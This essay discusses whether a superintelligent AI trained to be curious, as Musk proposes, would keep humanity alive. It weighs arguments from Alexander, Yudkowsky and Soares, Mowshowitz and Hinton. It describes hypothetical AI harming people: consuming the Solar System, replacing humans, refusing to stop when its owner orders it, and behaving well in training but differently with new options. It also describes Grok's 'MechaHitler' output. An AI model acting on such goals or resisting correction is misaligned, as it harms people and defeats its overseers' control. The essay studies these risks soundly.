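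Curiosity can also run out. Alexander mentions scientists who made colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then went back to other experiments once they had seen it, such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Musk said something similar to Patel while discussing the idea that we live in a simulation. He said that we terminate our own simulations when they get boring, and concluded that we should keep things interesting, which would be hard for humanity to do forever.

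Whether humans would interest a more capable AI depends on how its designers define curiosity. They could reward it for encountering things it cannot predict. Alexander correctly warns that by some formal measures of complexity, random noise is more interesting than people. One such measure is the length of the shortest exact description, which for a random string is about the length of the string itself. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which take up roughly 775 megabytes at two bits a letter, and its many repeats allow further compression. An 800-megabyte file of coin tosses is therefore more complex than a genome by this measure.

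Researchers have seen a mild version of this problem. In 2018 Yuri Burda and his colleagues rewarded a program for seeing things it could not predict. They put it in a maze with a television that showed random pictures when the program pressed a button. The program took much longer to learn its way to the goal than it did without the television.

Another way to make an AI curious is to reward it for getting better at predicting things. This avoids the first definition's problem, that the AI may prefer static to people, because predictions of random noise don't improve with practice. But the AI may still lose interest in people once it has learned as much about them as it can. A definition that kept it interested in humans in particular, and in humans living normal lives, would have to describe most of what we value about our lives. If we could write that definition and train an AI to follow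 it, we would have little need to make it curious.

Understanding is a different goal, and it could be worse for us. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, notes that the question "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is nowhere. Alexander's version is an AI that empties the Solar System to be sure of knowing every fact about it. These objections hold for an AI that wants as few unanswered questions as possible, but they are weaker for one that likes having questions to answer, which is closer to what most people mean by curiosity.

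An AI may not need curiosity to decide what to study. It could instead calculate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do by its own goals if it learns something before acting. Suppose it has two plans for dealing with aliens. The right one will score 100 and the wrong one 0, and it has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right one. If studying humans would raise that chance to 70 per cent, its expected score would rise from 60 to 70, and it would do the study if that took resources worth less than 10 points to it. Once it had the answer, studying us further would not help it choose between the plans.

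In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would most likely work this way, because pleasure in discovery can waste time on useless puzzles. It could still investigate odd patches of ground for no obvious reason, having noticed that doing so is sometimes useful. They don't claim this is certain, since an AI could acquire a liking for discovery in training, much as people did through evolution. Musk plans to train that liking in deliberately, so their argument mainly shows that he could not count on it appearing without such training.

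### The best case for Musk

Musk told Patel that we are more interesting than rocks. Mowshowitz replies that an AI would compare us with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy, not just with rocks. Alexander asks whether sentient lizard-people would be more interesting, and if so, whether the AI would replace us with them. Yudkowsky and Soares think there would "inevitably" be far more interesting ways to use our matter and energy.

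Musk gave his best answer when Patel asked why the AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than people. He argued that if the AI eliminated humanity, it would gain only a few more robots or solar cells and lose all the information in humanity, including how humanity might develop. A mind with billions of identical robots would learn very little from one more. Patel and Mowshowitz both point out that the robots need not be identical, but Musk's point about small gains still partly holds.

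Suppose that what the AI learns about a subject grows with the square root of the resources it spends, so that quadrupling the resources doubles the knowledge. To learn as much as possible overall, it should divide its resources in proportion to the square of how interesting each subject is. If there is one other subject, a thousand times as interesting as we are, we get about a millionth of the total. For an AI that used all of the Sun's light, our share would be about 2,200 times the light that reaches the Earth.

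If there are a billion such subjects, our share falls to one part in 10^15, or about 380 gigawatts. That would grow food for roughly 40 million people if crops stored 1 per cent of it. And if the AI's knowledge grew in direct proportion to its spending, with no falling off, we would get nothing, because the best subject would take everything. So "inevitably" is too strong. There may well be more interesting things than people, but it does not follow that a curious AI would spend nothing on us. (It could still spend our share on tanks and simulations.)

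The permanence of extinction also supports Musk's argument. An AI that did not yet know which questions it would want to ask in a thousand years would have a reason to keep humans as a source of answers, just as people freeze old blood samples in case somebody invents a new test. But a good record of humans, like the samples, would preserve some of that value.

The second reason is that the AI did not design us. It could build many kinds of mind, but they would all reflect the AI's own ideas about how to build one. We would be the only technological species within reach that had evolved without its help, and so its only independent evidence about how such species turn out. An alien observer would have the same reason to watch us. It is also the strongest reason for keeping people free, since interfering would spoil the evidence.

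This argument is weaker for an AI on Earth than for aliens with a hidden probe. People would already be talking to the AI, working with it and reorganising their lives around it, so it could no longer find out what humanity would have done alone. It could still find out how humanity develops alongside AI, which may be what Musk has in mind. But Musk also wants what he calls "an age of plenty", and an observer that refused to interfere would not provide one or help us stop epidemics.

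Musk told Patel that the plan's success is only a matter of probability, and that trying is better than not trying. That is a fair argument if the alternative is an AI with no interest in us. Alexander instead compares the plan with an AI that follows orders. Its owner can order it to be curious, and can also tell it to stop if it starts cutting people up. An AI whose first aim is curiosity might not stop. An obedient AI is also dangerous, because its owner may give it harmful orders, but the owner can still correct a mistake.

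### What an AI trained on our writings could still learn from us

Premise 1, that the more capable party already knows whatever we know, starts out much closer to the truth for an AI than for aliens. Aliens would have to find out what people know, whereas AI companies have already trained their models on a large part of what people have published. The models mainly lack what nobody has published, such as how an experienced nurse can tell that a patient is about to get worse, and whatever people will think of next. An AI can get some of this by asking, because people already talk to it.

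An AI could learn from us without finding us interesting. At present, people choose what it works on, and it asks them questions because the answers help with the task. An AI that chose its own projects might consult people constantly or never again, and we can infer little about which from how it behaves now.

### Whether it would also learn to care

Training on human writing could affect an AI's motives as well as its knowledge. Alexander thinks language models are surprisingly well suited to being given moral principles. In his view, developers should first get AI to follow orders reliably. Later they might ask it to follow the idea of morality in human literature, and then what that idea would become if people were wiser and reasoned better.

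*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, replies that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird." A model can learn to predict what kind people write without becoming kind, as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. But after training a model to predict, AI companies also reward it for behaving well, and the dispute is about what that produces. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to behave well in familiar conditions but differently once it has new options, just as appetites that once led people to healthy food now lead them to Oreos.

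They argue that developers cannot choose an AI's motives precisely, and cite what happened when xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This was a striking failure for a company whose safety plan depends on a love of truth. But one incident involving one model shows only that an instruction can go badly wrong. It doesn't show that training can never make an AI care about people.

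If human attitudes carry over to AI, the comparison with animals is better evidence about AI than about aliens. Its main weakness is that all the evidence comes from humans, but this matters less for an AI trained on human writing, which might be partly human in its outlook. This is only partly reassuring, because human writing includes arguments for sparing animals but also a great deal that treats eating them as normal.

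Even our wish to protect nature is selective. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the attention given to pandas with the neglect of the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog. They also ask whether people with better technology would leave parasites as they are or alter the ones whose larvae eat their hosts alive. An AI with a similar wish might preserve humanity but remove loneliness or music, a kind of change humans have not made to chimpanzees.

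Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has suggested giving AI a stronger motive than interest in humans. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby. He proposed building AI with something like a maternal instinct, so that it would think of us as its children, whereas Musk wants Grok to think of him as its father. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such an instinct.

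Under Hinton's proposal, unlike Musk's, an AI's reason for keeping humans would not depend on finding them interesting. A mother would keep her baby even if it were dull and she had nothing left to learn about babies. She also wants it to be well, which a curious observer might not.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. Human parents expect to hand over control as their children grow up, but an AI far ahead of us might never think we were ready.

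The comparison also assumes that an AI would respond to us as a mother does, which would be the hardest part to build. A baby's crying works on its mother because evolution had millions of years to shape her response, yet some mammals still abandon or eat their young. Developers would have to produce the same response by training and then find out whether it was real. Teaching an AI to sound motherly is probably easy, but testing whether it would still look after us once it needed nothing from us is much harder, because the test that matters would come after we had lost the power to retrain it.
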